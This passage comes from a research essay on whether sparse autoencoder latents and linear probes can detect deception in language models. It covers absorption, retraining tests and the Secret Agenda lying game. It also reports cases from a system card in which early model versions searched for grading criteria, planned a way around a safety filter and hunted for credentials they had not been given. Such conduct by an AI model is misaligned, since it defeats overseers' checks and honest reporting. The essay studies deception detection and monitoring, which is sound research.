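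**Step 5.** The "poker" latent fires on all 34 bluffs but on only one of the 40 honest remarks about cards, so it tracks bluffing rather than card games. If it fired on every remark about cards, it would add the deception direction to the honest ones too, and could not explain the difference. The researcher then removes the probe direction from the "poker" latent's decoder direction. The remainder has a cosine similarity of −0.25 with the "deception" latent's encoder and 0.01 with its decoder. Absorption, unlike hedging, produces this kind of asymmetry, but Chanin and colleagues warn in "A is for Absorption" that an encoder and decoder can differ for other reasons.

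**Step 6.** After each bluff, the researcher asks the model whether its statement was true, and subtracts the logit for "yes" from the logit for "no". Ablating the "poker" latent lowers this score by 2.4 on average, and ablating any other latent lowers it by at most 0.3. If the researcher keeps the part of the "poker" latent's contribution that lies along the probe direction and removes the rest, the score drops by only 0.2. The model therefore uses that part to answer the question, but this does not show that it used the same information to produce the bluff.

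Absorption is a good explanation for 34 of the 38 missed bluffs. The probe also missed the other four, so the model may not represent the concept in those cases.

### Information the model may not use

The model may never use what the probe finds, so it is a mistake to stop after step 2. *Before the Choice* cites earlier work in which probes accurately detected properties that a model did not need for its task. A model that has read its cards and its own statement could easily represent the mismatch between them without having any goal of deceiving. A researcher who uses the probe to argue that a "deception" latent should have fired therefore has evidence that the model represents something like deception, but much weaker evidence about its goals.

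Ablation comes closer to testing what the model uses, but its results are easy to misread. A common test removes the probe direction from the whole activation vector and checks whether the model gets worse at its task. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) found that this doesn't remove the information. A new probe trained on the altered activations recovered the original accuracy in every case tested. In one model that tracks the depth of nested brackets, probe accuracy was 1.000 both before and after the removal.

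This can happen whenever the activations contain the same information twice. Suppose a model stores a value $y$ in two coordinates, as $(y, y)$, and the probe uses the first. Removing that coordinate leaves $(0, y)$, from which a new probe can still read $y$. The model's performance falls sharply if it also uses the first coordinate, but doesn't change if it uses the second. In the second case, the researcher may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't need $y$.

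The drop of 2.4 in step 6 still shows that the model's answer is sensitive to what one latent writes. But even if the drop had been zero, the model might have been using another copy of the information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* raises the related problem that other pathways can compensate for whatever a researcher ablates.

Jiang recommends removing one probe direction after another until no linear probe beats chance, then comparing the drop in performance with the drop from removing the same number of random directions. In two pretrained models, this reduced accuracy by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while removing random directions reduced it by less than 3%. His models are small, and their tasks, such as counting brackets, are far simpler than deception. The method also removes only information that a linear probe can detect, so a model could still be using information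 stored nonlinearly.

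## Retraining the autoencoder as a test

In the card-game example, the "deception" latent missed 38 of 40 bluffs, and on 34 of those a "poker" latent supplied most of the deception direction. If the pressure toward sparsity caused these misses, training that removes the incentive for absorption should prevent them. A researcher can train a new SAE on the same activations with a method that resists absorption, then look for a general latent that fires on lies of every kind, including the 34 bluffs. If none appears, the absorption explanation loses support.

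An SAE trains without labels, so if retraining produces a general latent that fires on the bluffs, that is better evidence that bluffs share a direction with other lies than a linear probe's success.

### Tied weights

Absorption depends on a latent's encoder and decoder pointing in different directions, so the simplest remedy is to tie their weights, which makes the two directions the same. In the earlier proof, a parent latent that does not fire on the child has the encoder direction $f_1 - f_2$. With tied weights, its decoder direction would also be $f_1 - f_2$, so it would make the reconstruction less accurate by subtracting the child from inputs that don't contain it.

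This seemed to solve absorption in toy models. But when chanind and Till (2024) trained tied SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the latents still appeared to show absorption "or something similar", so they went back to toy models to find out why. *Broken Latents* reports that tied SAEs fail when they have fewer latents than there are true features.

The hedging calculation suggests a reason: its single latent had tied weights, yet the best direction still tilted toward the child. A language model very likely has more features than any SAE has latents, so tied weights are a poor basis for the test. (The post uses "absorption" loosely, for any latent that mixes features. Some of what it found on Gemma may be hedging.)

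### Matryoshka SAEs

Bart Bussmann and colleagues introduced the Matryoshka SAE in 2025. It orders its latents and trains several nested dictionaries at once, each made of the first $m$ latents for some set of sizes $M$. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the reconstruction loss as a sum over those sizes:

$$\sum_{m \in M} \|a - \hat{a}_m\|_2^2$$

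Here $\hat{a}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone. Training the early latents to reconstruct the input without the later ones pushes them toward broad, frequent features.

The effect on absorption is easy to see in the $\delta$ proof. Put the parent's latent in the small dictionary and the child's only in the large one. When both features occur, the parent's latent fires at $1-\delta$, and the small dictionary has nothing to supply the missing $\delta f_1$. Its squared error rises by $\delta^2$. The part of the loss that depends on $\delta$ becomes

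$$p_{11}\,(\delta^2 - \lambda\,\delta)$$

which is lowest at $\delta = \lambda/2$. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the parent's latent would fire at 0.95 on the child, instead of 0 as in the original proof. Matryoshka SAEs usually use batch TopK and not an L1 penalty, so the formula is only a guide.

It also assumes that the two latents are in different groups. If a "deception" latent and a "bluffing" latent are added in the same group, every reconstruction that includes one includes the other, and the nested loss gives no protection against absorption. This could easily happen with deception. In one Matryoshka SAE with 65,536 latents, the smallest dictionary had 2,048, and a concept that is rare in web text may not have a latent among them.

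Chanin and colleagues found that Matryoshka training reduces absorption but increases hedging, because the inner dictionaries are effectively very narrow SAEs. A new general latent might therefore fire on the bluffs because it includes part of the "card game" direction, not because it detects deception. Testing the latent on the 40 honest remarks about cards would check for this.

### Tree SAEs

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) rules out the gap more directly. It arranges latents in layers and assigns each one a parent from a lower layer, or an imaginary root. During training, it sets a child latent to zero whenever its parent is inactive. A nested reconstruction loss like that of the Matryoshka SAE pushes parent and child to reconstruct the child's concept together. The method also periodically moves dead latents to parents that need more children.

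On GPT-2 Small, Tree SAEs with about 24,000 latents had much less absorption than a TopK SAE and roughly as much as Matryoshka SAEs. They also reconstructed the activations better than either. However, they had more dead latents than other designs, which Cao and colleagues attribute to their rigid structure.

The gate makes the retraining test harder to interpret, because a parent that fires with its child may do so only by construction. In one Tree SAE, a latent for times and days, such as "today" and "morning", fired weakly whenever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" fired, so co-occurrence alone would make the politics latent its child. Another latent had no clear meaning but fired on about 20% of tokens, and most interpretable latents qualified as its children.

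Cao and colleagues therefore also train a probe for the child's concept and require the decoder directions of both latents to align with it. A test for absorption should apply the same requirement to a new "deception" latent. Activating above zero on the bluffs is not enough; the latent should also contribute a good part of the probe direction there.

Each latent in the tree also has only one parent, but bluffing belongs under both "deception" and "card games". If training puts the bluffing latent under "card games", the gate doesn't keep "deception" active, and the bluffing latent can still absorb the deception direction. The nested loss may prevent this.

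### Penalizing redundant latents across a batch

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, leave the architecture alone and add a penalty that compares inputs. For each latent, they find the one with the most similar decoder direction and add up the lengths of the two latents' activity vectors over a whole batch:

$$\rho^2\left(\|Z_i\|_2 + \|Z_j\|_2\right)$$

$Z_i$ lists the activity of latent $i$ on every input in the batch, and $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of the two decoder directions, or zero if that is negative.

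In a batch of 100 inputs with the toy model's proportions, 20 have the parent feature alone and 5 have both parent and child. Both decoder directions have length 1.

| | Total activity (L1) | Sum of the two lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | 25 + 5 = 30 | √25 + √5 ≈ 7.24 |
| Complete absorption | 20 + 7.1 = 27.1 | √20 + √10 ≈ 7.63 |

The L1 penalty favors absorption, while the sum of lengths favors separate latents unless the child is present in more than half of the parent's occurrences. The weight $\rho^2$ still helps in that case, since it is zero for decoders at right angles and 0.5 for this absorbed pair.

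Jin and colleagues compared the method with others on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using SAEs with 65,536 latents, about 100 of them active per token. They trained each design five times with different random seeds. OrtSAE, one of their baselines, penalizes similar decoder directions regardless of how strongly the latents fire. The last column is a fidelity score, where 1 means the model's predictions don't change when the reconstruction replaces the activations.

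| Design | First-letter absorption | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Batch TopK | 19.1% ± 2.4 | 0.962 |
| OrtSAE | 8.2% ± 2.0 | 0.962 |
| C²R | 6.6% ± 1.9 | 0.963 |
| Matryoshka | 3.6% ± 0.7 | 0.960 |

The paper states at one point that C²R had the lowest absorption in these runs, but its reported figures are lowest for Matryoshka. Fidelity was slightly lower, with the shift in the model's predictions about 6% larger than for Batch TopK. On Llama 3 8B, absorption was 14.7% for Batch TopK, 4.1% for C²R and 3.5% for Matryoshka. On Qwen3 8B, it was below 1% for every design, so there was little absorption to remove.

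How C²R achieves this is less clear for spelling than for the toy case. The "short" latent's decoder had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe. If its overlap with the main latent for S was similar, $\rho^2$ would be about 0.014. The "short" latent's nearest neighbor is also more likely to be another latent for length than the one for S. Part of the improvement could come from pushing decoder directions apart in general, which would also reduce the chance overlaps that inflate SAEBench's absorption score. Jin and colleagues use SAEBench's code, so the drop in their score may overstate how many gaps have closed.

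### A parent that fires, but weakly

An absorption score near zero doesn't guarantee that the general latent works well. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) compared six SAE designs on image data, including a Matryoshka SAE with nested dictionary sizes and another with nested levels of sparsity. They measured how often a parent latent fires when its child does, how often it fires at least as strongly as the child, and whether the two activations rise and fall together.

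The Matryoshka SAEs reduced what the paper calls hard absorption, in which the parent latent does not fire. They were still prone to a soft form, in which both latents fire but the parent fires more weakly as the child fires more strongly. This resembles the partial absorption in the toy models. A researcher who finds a new "deception" latent should therefore compare how strongly it fires on the bluffs and on other lies, not just record whether it fires.

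A parent latent that fires weakly may be accurate. Grandien and colleagues point out that a model may have high confidence that something is an egg but less confidence that it is a chicken's egg. Similarly, the "deception" latent might fire weakly on a bluff because the model represents bluffing as only mildly deceptive. A probe trained on other lies can help distinguish this case from soft absorption, in which the activation vector still lies far along the probe direction and another latent supplies the part that the "deception" latent does not.

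The evidence is limited because it comes from images, not text, and because for most designs the team had to infer which latents were parents from how often latents fired together. That method would probably have missed a parent that never fired with its child.

### General latents the model may not use

A method that rewards hierarchy can produce a hierarchy even when the model has none. H-SAE, one of the six designs, builds a hierarchy into its structure. Its parent features fired reliably with their child features, but the child features were usually no more specific than the parents, so the hierarchy meant little.

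The C²R experiments give a similar reason for caution. When Jin and colleagues applied the penalty to all pairs of latents instead of only nearest neighbors, absorption fell to 2.6%, compared with 5.9% for the full method. But fidelity dropped from 0.963 to 0.944, and the average similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbor rose from 0.10 to 0.57. Forcing latents to merge also closes gaps in a latent's firing, so a "deception" latent from such an SAE might fire on the bluffs because training had fused several unrelated latents.

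To guard against this, the researcher can ablate the new latent on the bluffs and check whether the model's answers change. Martin-Linares and Ling use an estimate that takes less compute when there are many latents to test. They score each latent by multiplying its activity by the gradient of the model's next-token loss along its decoder direction, which approximates how much the latent affects the prediction. In each of seven rounds, they trained a Matryoshka SAE, kept the smallest set of latents that accounted for 90% of the total score, and carried those latents' encoder directions into the next round. Of the roughly 65,000 latents in the dictionary, only 197 were kept in both of the last two rounds.

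Absence from such a list is weak evidence about deception, because the score favors latents that matter for predicting ordinary text. Computing the score on the bluffs would be more useful. Survival from round to round is also weaker evidence than it seems, because each round began with the encoder directions of the latents selected in the previous round already frozen.

### Other seeds

Two SAEs trained on the same data by the same method can differ because of their random starting weights. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, measured where these differences lie. They calculate each latent's share of its SAE's total energy (average squared activity), then reassign one SAE's energy to the other's latents so that the energy moves the smallest total distance. Latents that fire together count as close.

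The strongest latents, which held half of the energy, accounted for 16% to 29% of the cost in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and a small story-writing model. The weakest, which held a tenth of the energy, accounted for 28% to 40%. A "deception" latent that rarely fires on web text would probably be in the weak group, so chance may explain why one SAE has it and another doesn't.

The researcher should therefore train several Matryoshka SAEs and several ordinary ones, all from new seeds. If four out of five Matryoshka SAEs have a general latent that fires on the bluffs and none of five ordinary ones do, the change in training is the likely reason. If three of the ordinary ones have it too, the gap in the original SAE may have been an accident of its seed.

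### Matching the new latent to the old one

If a retrained SAE has a latent that fires on the bluffs and on most other lies, it could be the old "deception" latent without the gap, or a different latent that happens to cover the bluffs. Suvorikova and colleagues compare three measures of similarity: whether two latents have the same decoder direction, whether they fire on the same inputs, and whether removing them changes the model's output in the same way. These measures can give completely different results. Two latents may have the same decoder direction but never fire together, or they may always fire together but have orthogonal decoder directions.

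For this test, the second measure has an awkward property. It is

$$\rho_{act} = \frac{E[h_j h_k]}{\sqrt{E[h_j^2]\,E[h_k^2]}}$$

where $h_j$ and $h_k$ are the activities of the two latents and $E$ is the average over inputs. If the new latent fires on every lie with strength 1, and the old one fires with the same strength on a share $R$ of them, $\rho_{act}$ equals $\sqrt{R}$. With 85% recall the similarity is 0.92, but with 5% recall it is only 0.22. A researcher who accepts only pairs above, say, 0.7 would reject the match in exactly the cases where absorption had done the most damage.

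The decoder direction is a better starting point. In the $\delta$ proof, the parent's decoder stays at $f_1$ no matter how much the child absorbs, so the old and new latents should have nearly the same decoder direction. The new latent should also fire on almost everything that activated the old one, plus the bluffs the old one missed.

Suvorikova and colleagues also work out what absorption should look like when energy moves from an SAE without the gap to one with it. Suppose the old "deception" latent fires on 850 of 1,000 equally strong lies, and a "bluffing" latent has absorbed the other 150. Then 85% of the new general latent's energy should go to the old "deception" latent and 15% to the old "bluffing" latent. If the 15% were scattered over many latents, or went to one unrelated to the bluffs, absorption would be a poor explanation. The result is exact only when no other latents are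 involved. In a full dictionary, every other latent competes for the same energy.

Such shares depend on the direction of comparison. Two SAEs trained on simple stories each had a latent for words like "mom" and "dad". One latent's energy went almost entirely (99%) to the other, but made up only 55% of the other's total. According to the paper, even a large share does not establish that two latents mean the same thing or affect the output equally.

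### How much the result should count

If the retrained SAE lacks a general deception latent, that counts against absorption only if retraining can fix absorption when it occurs. The experiment therefore needs a positive control, a known case of absorption in the same layer. For example, if the original SAE has a "starts with S" latent that fails to fire on "short", the retrained SAE should have one that does. Spelling is an imperfect control for deception, but if the retrained SAE fails even here, the experiment has hardly tested the absorption explanation.

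To illustrate the difference with invented probabilities, suppose the researcher starts out 50% confident in absorption, and hedging or forced merging would produce a general latent 20% of the time even if absorption were not the cause.

| Chance that the latent appears if absorption is the cause | Confidence if it appears | Confidence if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (the control works) | 78% | 27% |
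| 30% (the control fails) | 60% | 47% |

Either outcome should noticeably change the researcher's confidence if the control works, but without a working control, a missing latent lowers it by only three points. Running more seeds reduces the role of chance, but every run could still share the same fault, such as a smallest dictionary that is too small to include a latent for deception.

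## Deception and harmful-intent features that stayed silent

Tests for absorption and splitting are meant for cases like DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues' game, but neither their paper nor its appendix includes any. The paper suggests that the automatic labels may be wrong, or that the SAEs may not capture whatever produces the lies, but does not decide between these explanations.

### The Secret Agenda game

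DeLeeuw and colleagues adapted their game from the party game Secret Hitler. The model joins partway through the sixth round, after reading a prewritten transcript of the game so far. It is secretly the Fascist Leader and is standing for president, and if the others elect it, its side wins. Two players ask it directly which party it belongs to. It would probably lose if it admitted its role, but it could win by lying. A rule forbids lying in speeches, but nobody enforces it, and the new president can pardon anyone who breaks it.

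All 38 models lied at least once. That criterion is easy to meet, since the number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30, and Grok 3 lied in only two of its ten. Political vocabulary doesn't seem to be the cause, because all six models that played a version with snails and slugs also lied. But the prompt opens with an instruction to play ruthlessly to win, and the team accepts that this rules out any claim about spontaneous deception.

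For Gemma 2, the team searched Gemma Scope's labels for words such as "deception" and "falsehood". Four of the latents they found did not fire on most of the lies: 14971 ("deception and betrayal"), 6442 (deception and manipulation), 1741 (false statements by politicians), and 10248 (misinformation in the news). Only latent 5665 ("secrecy in interactions") fired reliably.

The paper doesn't give the number of speeches behind "most" or "reliably". The number matters because a latent that stays silent on ten lies in a row could still have a recall of up to 26%, at the 95% confidence level. If it stays silent on 30, the limit is about 10%. Both figures assume independent trials, and repeated runs of one prompt are not independent. The team calls its findings preliminary and warns that they may not apply to other SAEs.

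The same latents also failed to fire on some examples from an earlier study, in which GPT-4 played a stockbroker and hid its insider trading from its managers. This suggests that the latents have poor recall even for deception as a subject, which makes their failure to fire in the game less surprising. It isn't evidence about Gemma's own goals, because Gemma was only reading another model's lies.

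### Steering the labeled features

The team then tried to stop the lying by steering, which means setting a feature's activity by hand while the model writes. They used a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, with an SAE from the company Goodfire, and adjusted over 100 features with labels related to deception, secrecy or identity. The model kept claiming to be a snail. It lied whether the feature labeled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" was at its minimum or its maximum. Turning down a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning them, so the steering tool itself worked.

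Suppressing a feature is a poor test of absorption. If absorption has already silenced the general latent, suppressing it changes nothing. Splitting and a wrong label both predict much the same result. With splitting, the remaining latents still write the direction after one is suppressed. The appendix mentions that suppressing three features at once occasionally stopped the lying, as splitting would predict, but the model's answers also became badly incoherent. Without a comparison with three unrelated features, general damage to the model could explain the result just as well.

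Turning a feature up is more informative. Absorption leaves the general latent's decoder direction unchanged, so forcing the latent on should still add "deception" to the activations. Doing this in the game can't show much because the model is already lying. On prompts that normally produce honest answers, the team found only one feature that could make the model lie, "People falling for deception or trickery". This is some evidence that the other features were mislabeled rather than absorbed.

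The paper also reports a success on 149 prompts about insider trading, where the overall pattern of SAE activity separated the cases in which Llama made the trade from those in which it refused. It presents this as a signal of compliance that doesn't depend on labels. But making an illegal trade is different from lying about it. The four most discriminating features the paper lists are "quantity fields in structured data", "securities market regulation", "financial trading transactions" and "trade execution code patterns". These seem to represent the content of a trade, so the same separation could appear even if the SAE had no latent for deception.

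### What latent 5665 might be tracking

Latent 5665 fired on the lies while the "deception" latents did not, so it is the obvious candidate for absorption. It could also be one part of a split concept, or it could track only secrecy.

The third possibility has the most support. The prompt is full of hidden roles and secret loyalties, and in the speech the paper quotes, Gemma 2 promises transparency and opposes "hidden agendas". A latent for secrecy should fire on such text whether or not the speaker is lying. The paper reports no runs in which Gemma had an honest role, so we can't tell whether latent 5665 would have been silent in those.

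Absorption also needs a fairly strict hierarchy, which secrecy and deception don't have. People keep passwords, surprise parties and sealed bids secret without deceiving anyone. Going by the toy models, the "deception" latents should therefore fire weakly instead of going silent. If 5665 has completely absorbed "deception", its label must be too broad and the latent must be for something like lies that protect a secret.

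A simple control would separate the three explanations fairly well. It would give Gemma the role of a Liberal, leave the rest of the transcript unchanged, and insert the same speech claiming to be a Liberal. The speech would have the same wording in both versions but be true only in the new one.

| Latent 5665 | On the lying speech | On the honest speech | Latent 14971 on other lies |
|---|---|---|---|
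| Has absorbed "deception" | Fires and writes much of the deception direction | Silent | Fires on nearly every kind |
| Is a fragment of "deception" | Fires and writes much of the deception direction | Silent | Fires on one kind, such as betrayal |
| Tracks only secrecy | Fires but writes little of the deception direction | Fires about as often | Could do either |

Suppose the feature fires on 47 of 50 lying speeches and 45 of 50 honest ones (invented numbers). Its recall for lies is 94%, high enough to call reliable, but only 51% of the speeches on which it fires are lies, about the same as picking speeches at random. The phrase "reliably activated" in the original experiment could describe a feature like this.

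If feature 5665 is silent on the honest speeches, the researcher still has to rule out that it responds to the word "Fascist" in the role assignment, which some games with the Liberals as the secret minority would do. Measuring how much of the deception direction 5665 writes, and ablating the feature, is worthwhile only after that. The last column needs a broad collection of lies from outside the game, because absorption and splitting look the same on a single kind of lie.

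### A probe that found harmful intent when single latents did not

There are better measurements for harmful intent, a concept related to deception. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs help to detect it in a user's prompt. They expected a classifier using a few latents to work better on unfamiliar prompts than a linear probe on the raw activations, because it would be less able to learn accidental patterns.

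They trained the classifiers on layer 20 activations from Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 harmful and harmless requests from two public datasets. To make the task harder, they wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They made some harmful-looking requests innocent, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained. The final test used 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises the classifiers had not seen.

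The team scored each method by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on held-out prompts like those in the training data and over 0.999 on the new jailbreaks. The best single latent couldn't fit the training data. Classifiers with about 20 latents fit the training data and did well on similar prompts, but they were distinctly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

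Was the information missing from the SAE, or spread over several latents? The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions, which contain everything the latents write. Compared with a probe on the raw activations, the loss for the original Gemma Scope SAEs was:

| Prompts | Loss in score |
|---|---|
| Training | 0.00087 |
| Familiar kind, held out | 0.0018 |
| New datasets and jailbreaks | 0.048 |

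On familiar prompts the reconstruction kept nearly everything the probe needed, yet no single latent was good enough. That fits splitting, though it also fits a concept that was never one thing in the model. On the new prompts the loss was about 27 times larger. Splitting and absorption can't easily account for that part, so the SAE has probably dropped something. (The probe on reconstructions learned only from familiar prompts, so the information may also have survived in a form it had not learned to use. Training a probe on reconstructions of the new prompts would settle this.)

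Smith and colleagues name absorption as one known way that latents get warped, but they did not test for it here. Their possible explanations include directions missing from the dictionary, concepts the SAE learned badly, and latents that represent accidental patterns in the data as well as the real signal. They also suggest that "harmful intent" may be a fuzzy category that no small set of the model's own concepts adds up to. They guess that a mixture is responsible, which seems right given the two kinds of loss. The team has since made basic SAE research a lower priority.

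The result is the best evidence so far that a labeled latent's silence can mislead about whether a safety-relevant concept is present. But the harmful intent here is the user's, and recognizing it might use quite different features from the model having a harmful aim itself.

### The same weakness on other concepts

Results on harmful intent alone could reflect an unlucky choice of concept. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared SAE-based classifiers with ordinary ones on 113 datasets, with topics ranging from front-page headlines to the sex of historical figures. They added SAE classifiers to a set of five standard methods, chose the method with the best validation score for each dataset, and measured whether performance improved. With plenty of balanced data, the SAE classifier was chosen for 14 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Adding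 SAE classifiers gave no meaningful average improvement when data were scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabeled.

In one of their examples, a latent for mentions of living rooms separated English sentences that contained the phrase from those that didn't with a score of 0.99. On French translations of the same sentences, the score fell to 0.64, and the latent did not fire on the French phrase at all. It would have looked reliable to anyone who had measured its recall only in English. A "deception" latent with excellent recall on web text could fail on game transcripts in the same way.

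The study also found a latent that identified places in Italy with a score of 0.989, although its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". In the Secret Agenda experiment, the team found its latents by searching the labels, so it would have missed a latent that tracked lying very well but had a similarly inaccurate label.

### Lies that share no direction

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, compared SAE latents with raw activations on lies themselves. They used layer 31 of Gemma 2 27B and an SAE with 131,072 latents, and trained the same classifiers on both. The training data were 1,000 examples from a collection of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. The test data came from Liars' Bench, a benchmark with several very different kinds of lie. These are the AUROC scores for logistic regression, the plainest classifier:

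| Kind of lie | Raw activations | SAE latents | Ceiling, raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt tells the model to convince the user of something false about itself | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| The model denies knowing the user's gender, which its training told it to keep secret | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| The model gives a wrong answer to a question about dangerous knowledge | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
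| The model denies knowing how to do something dangerous | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 |

For the last column, a separate probe was trained on half the examples of each kind of lie and tested on the other half. The probes used activations from a follow-up question about whether the answer had been deceptive.

The SAE lost little information, so its latents still held most of what the classifiers could use. This doesn't show that any individual "deception" latent tracks deception, because the classifiers could combine latents from the whole dictionary. Moustafa and colleagues did not test single latents.

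For absorption, the gap between the first two columns and the ceiling matters more than the gap between raw activations and latents. Gemma's activations distinguish lies from honest answers within each kind, at least when the researcher asks about the answers afterwards. But what the classifiers learned from the training lies barely generalized to three of the four kinds, and on the remaining kind they ranked lies as more honest than truthful answers. On another model, Mistral Small, the score for that kind was as low as 0.13.

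If bluffs, fabrications and denials of dangerous knowledge share no direction, the model has no general "deception" feature for a "bluffing" latent to absorb. A general deception latent would then stay silent because the model represents each kind of lie separately, with no concept that covers them all. Harmful intent seems different, since a single direction transferred almost perfectly to new jailbreaks.

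This reading of the lie results is uncertain. The team admits that the training examples were artificial and very different from the test prompts, which probably explains part of the reversal. They used only one layer for the SAE comparison and ran no significance tests. A better training set might reveal a shared direction.

### No answer key for intent

Anyone can check that "short" starts with S. To call a statement a lie, a researcher has to check that it is false, that the model represents it as false, and that the model makes it in order to mislead. The first can be checked against the prompt, which assigns the model's role in the game. The second can be tested by asking the model about its role in a separate copy of the conversation. The third is more or less the goal hypothesis.

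Probes have the same problem because they are trained on labels. Suppose a researcher believes that Gemma has the goal of deceiving the other players, labels its speeches "deceptive" for that reason, and trains a probe to tell them from honest speeches. The probe's success can't confirm the researcher's belief or show that the silent latent missed a deception concept that was present, because the probe would work equally well if it detected the assigned role or the mismatch between role and speech.

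*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that calling behavior strategic deception is a claim about what the model would do in other situations. It gives the example of a stick insect, whose body is highly adapted to create false beliefs in observers, though the insect isn't strategically deceiving anyone. One could test for strategic deception in the game by changing the rules so that an admission wins the election. If the model still claims to be a Liberal, it was not lying to win. DeLeeuw and colleagues say future work should include more control conditions.

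Role-play makes deception even harder to label. A model that writes a villain's speech is producing falsehoods on request, and it is unclear whether that counts as deception by the model. The same paper notes that role-play makes deceptive examples much easier to obtain, so many of the available examples, including Secret Agenda, have this ambiguity.

A model's written reasoning can help label deception because it can reveal a purpose that the speech alone doesn't. Before its speech, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that it could lie because the system had no way to verify its claim. Qwen3-8B wrote that its aim as Fascist Leader was to win. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* considers labels based on such reasoning sound for current models, though not necessarily for future ones. However, DeLeeuw and colleagues checked latents in Gemma 2, and the reasoning they quote comes from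 other models. Qwen3-8B's weights are public, so researchers could repeat the experiment on that model and compare its latents with its stated reasons.

### Lies on instruction

Researchers usually get around the problem by telling the model to lie. They give it a list of facts and ask for true statements in half the cases and false ones in the other half, so they can tell which statements are false without assuming anything about the model's goals. This is the closest thing to ground truth available for deception. It is good enough to measure whether a "deception" latent fires when the model contradicts the facts it was given, and a latent that fails even this test is probably mislabeled.

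An instructed lie, however, may have little in common with the lies that worry people. The model is doing what the user asked, so its activations may mainly represent obedience or acting. A probe trained on such lies could then fail on uninstructed ones, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the concept was absent. In the worst case, the probe would mark the uninstructed lies as honest, like the classifiers in the last row of the table above.

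In that table, the classifiers did clearly better than chance on only one kind of lie, the kind where the prompt told the model to mislead. They failed on the two kinds involving dangerous knowledge, which are closer to lies a model tells without being told to. But even the labels for these two kinds depend on comparing the model's answers with those it gave in other contexts. A model that says it doesn't know how to make a weapon may be lying or just refusing politely.

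A reasonable compromise is to train the probe on instructed lies and test it on several other kinds, checking what the model believes separately for each kind. If the probe also detects those lies, they share a direction with the instructed ones, and a general deception latent that stays silent needs an explanation such as absorption. If it doesn't, the researcher has learned very little about the latent.

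### Concealment features that did fire

Deception-related features sometimes fire during misbehavior. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (2026), Anthropic's assessment of a new model, describes several that did. A "strategic manipulation" feature fired while an early version of the model searched a computer's files for the criteria used to grade its work. In another case, a safety filter blocked the model from writing a dangerous permission into a script. The model agreed that the filter was right, then planned a way around it. Features for evasion and secrecy fired as it wrote the plan, although the text didn't mention concealment.

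Anthropic chose its features differently from DeLeeuw and colleagues. For each concept on a list that included deception, an automated pipeline built pairs of contrasting examples and looked for features that distinguished them. This tests a feature on cases with and without the concept before anyone relies on it, whereas an ordinary automatic label is mostly based on texts where the feature fires. The selection method may explain some of the contrast with the game, but the model and the SAE also differed.

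The system card does not report recall, because the monitoring started from the features. It flagged transcripts in which a feature's highest activity was above the 99th percentile of a reference set, discarded groups in which the model was only reading or writing fiction about the concept, and passed the most worrying of the rest to people for review. This method would not have flagged misbehavior during which every chosen feature stayed silent.

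Even when a feature fires, the model's goal remains uncertain. The card's summary concludes that these early versions were aware that their actions were deceptive, but the detailed account of the blocked permission is less certain. A second method, which trains a model to describe activations in words, suggested that the model regarded its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic interprets the features as tracking the evasion of a check, not a belief that the evasion was wrong.

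The card also gives a reason to be careful with the steering results from the game. In one episode, an early version of the model searched for credentials it had not been given. Turning down a feature for "unsafe and risky code" reduced the searching because the model no longer considered doing it. Turning the feature up also reduced the searching, because the model recognized it as unsafe and refused. In some other settings, a moderate increase produced more misbehavior and a larger one produced less. A "deception" feature that fails to cause lying at its maximum setting might therefore still cause it at a lower one.

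## When absorption or splitting is a fair defence of a goal hypothesis

When a "deception" latent does not fire during a lie, a researcher who believes the model has the goal of deceiving people can, without contradiction, either give up that belief or attribute the failure to the SAE. Philosophers of science have argued about this kind of choice for over a century, and their work suggests a usable test for when attributing the failure to the SAE is reasonable.

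### Duhem and Quine on failed predictions

One of Duhem's examples concerns the speed of light in water. The particle theory of light predicted that light travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory predicted that it travels more slowly. Foucault found that it travels more slowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* recounts that Duhem denied this refuted the particle theory. The theory's prediction also relied on assumptions about how water acts on the particles, so the result proved only that the theory or at least one of those assumptions was false. Duhem thought physicists could have built a particle theory that fitted Foucault's result if they had cared to.

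Duhem meant his argument to apply only to physics. In 1951 the philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended it to everything people believe. Someone who believes that there are brick houses on Elm Street, and sees none, can give up the belief, or decide that they are on a different street, that they are wrong about what brick looks like, or that they are hallucinating. If the belief matters enough to them, they can keep it whatever they see.

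Quine thought some of these responses were more sensible than others. He observed that people usually make the smallest change that fits the new experience. The philosopher Larry Laudan complained that people treat the weak claim that a belief *can* survive any evidence as if it supported the much stronger claim that evidence can't settle what to believe.

For a silent latent, the whole set is the goal hypothesis plus the five premises about the model, the SAE and the label. Someone who appeals to absorption or splitting keeps the goal hypothesis and attributes the silence to a false premise.

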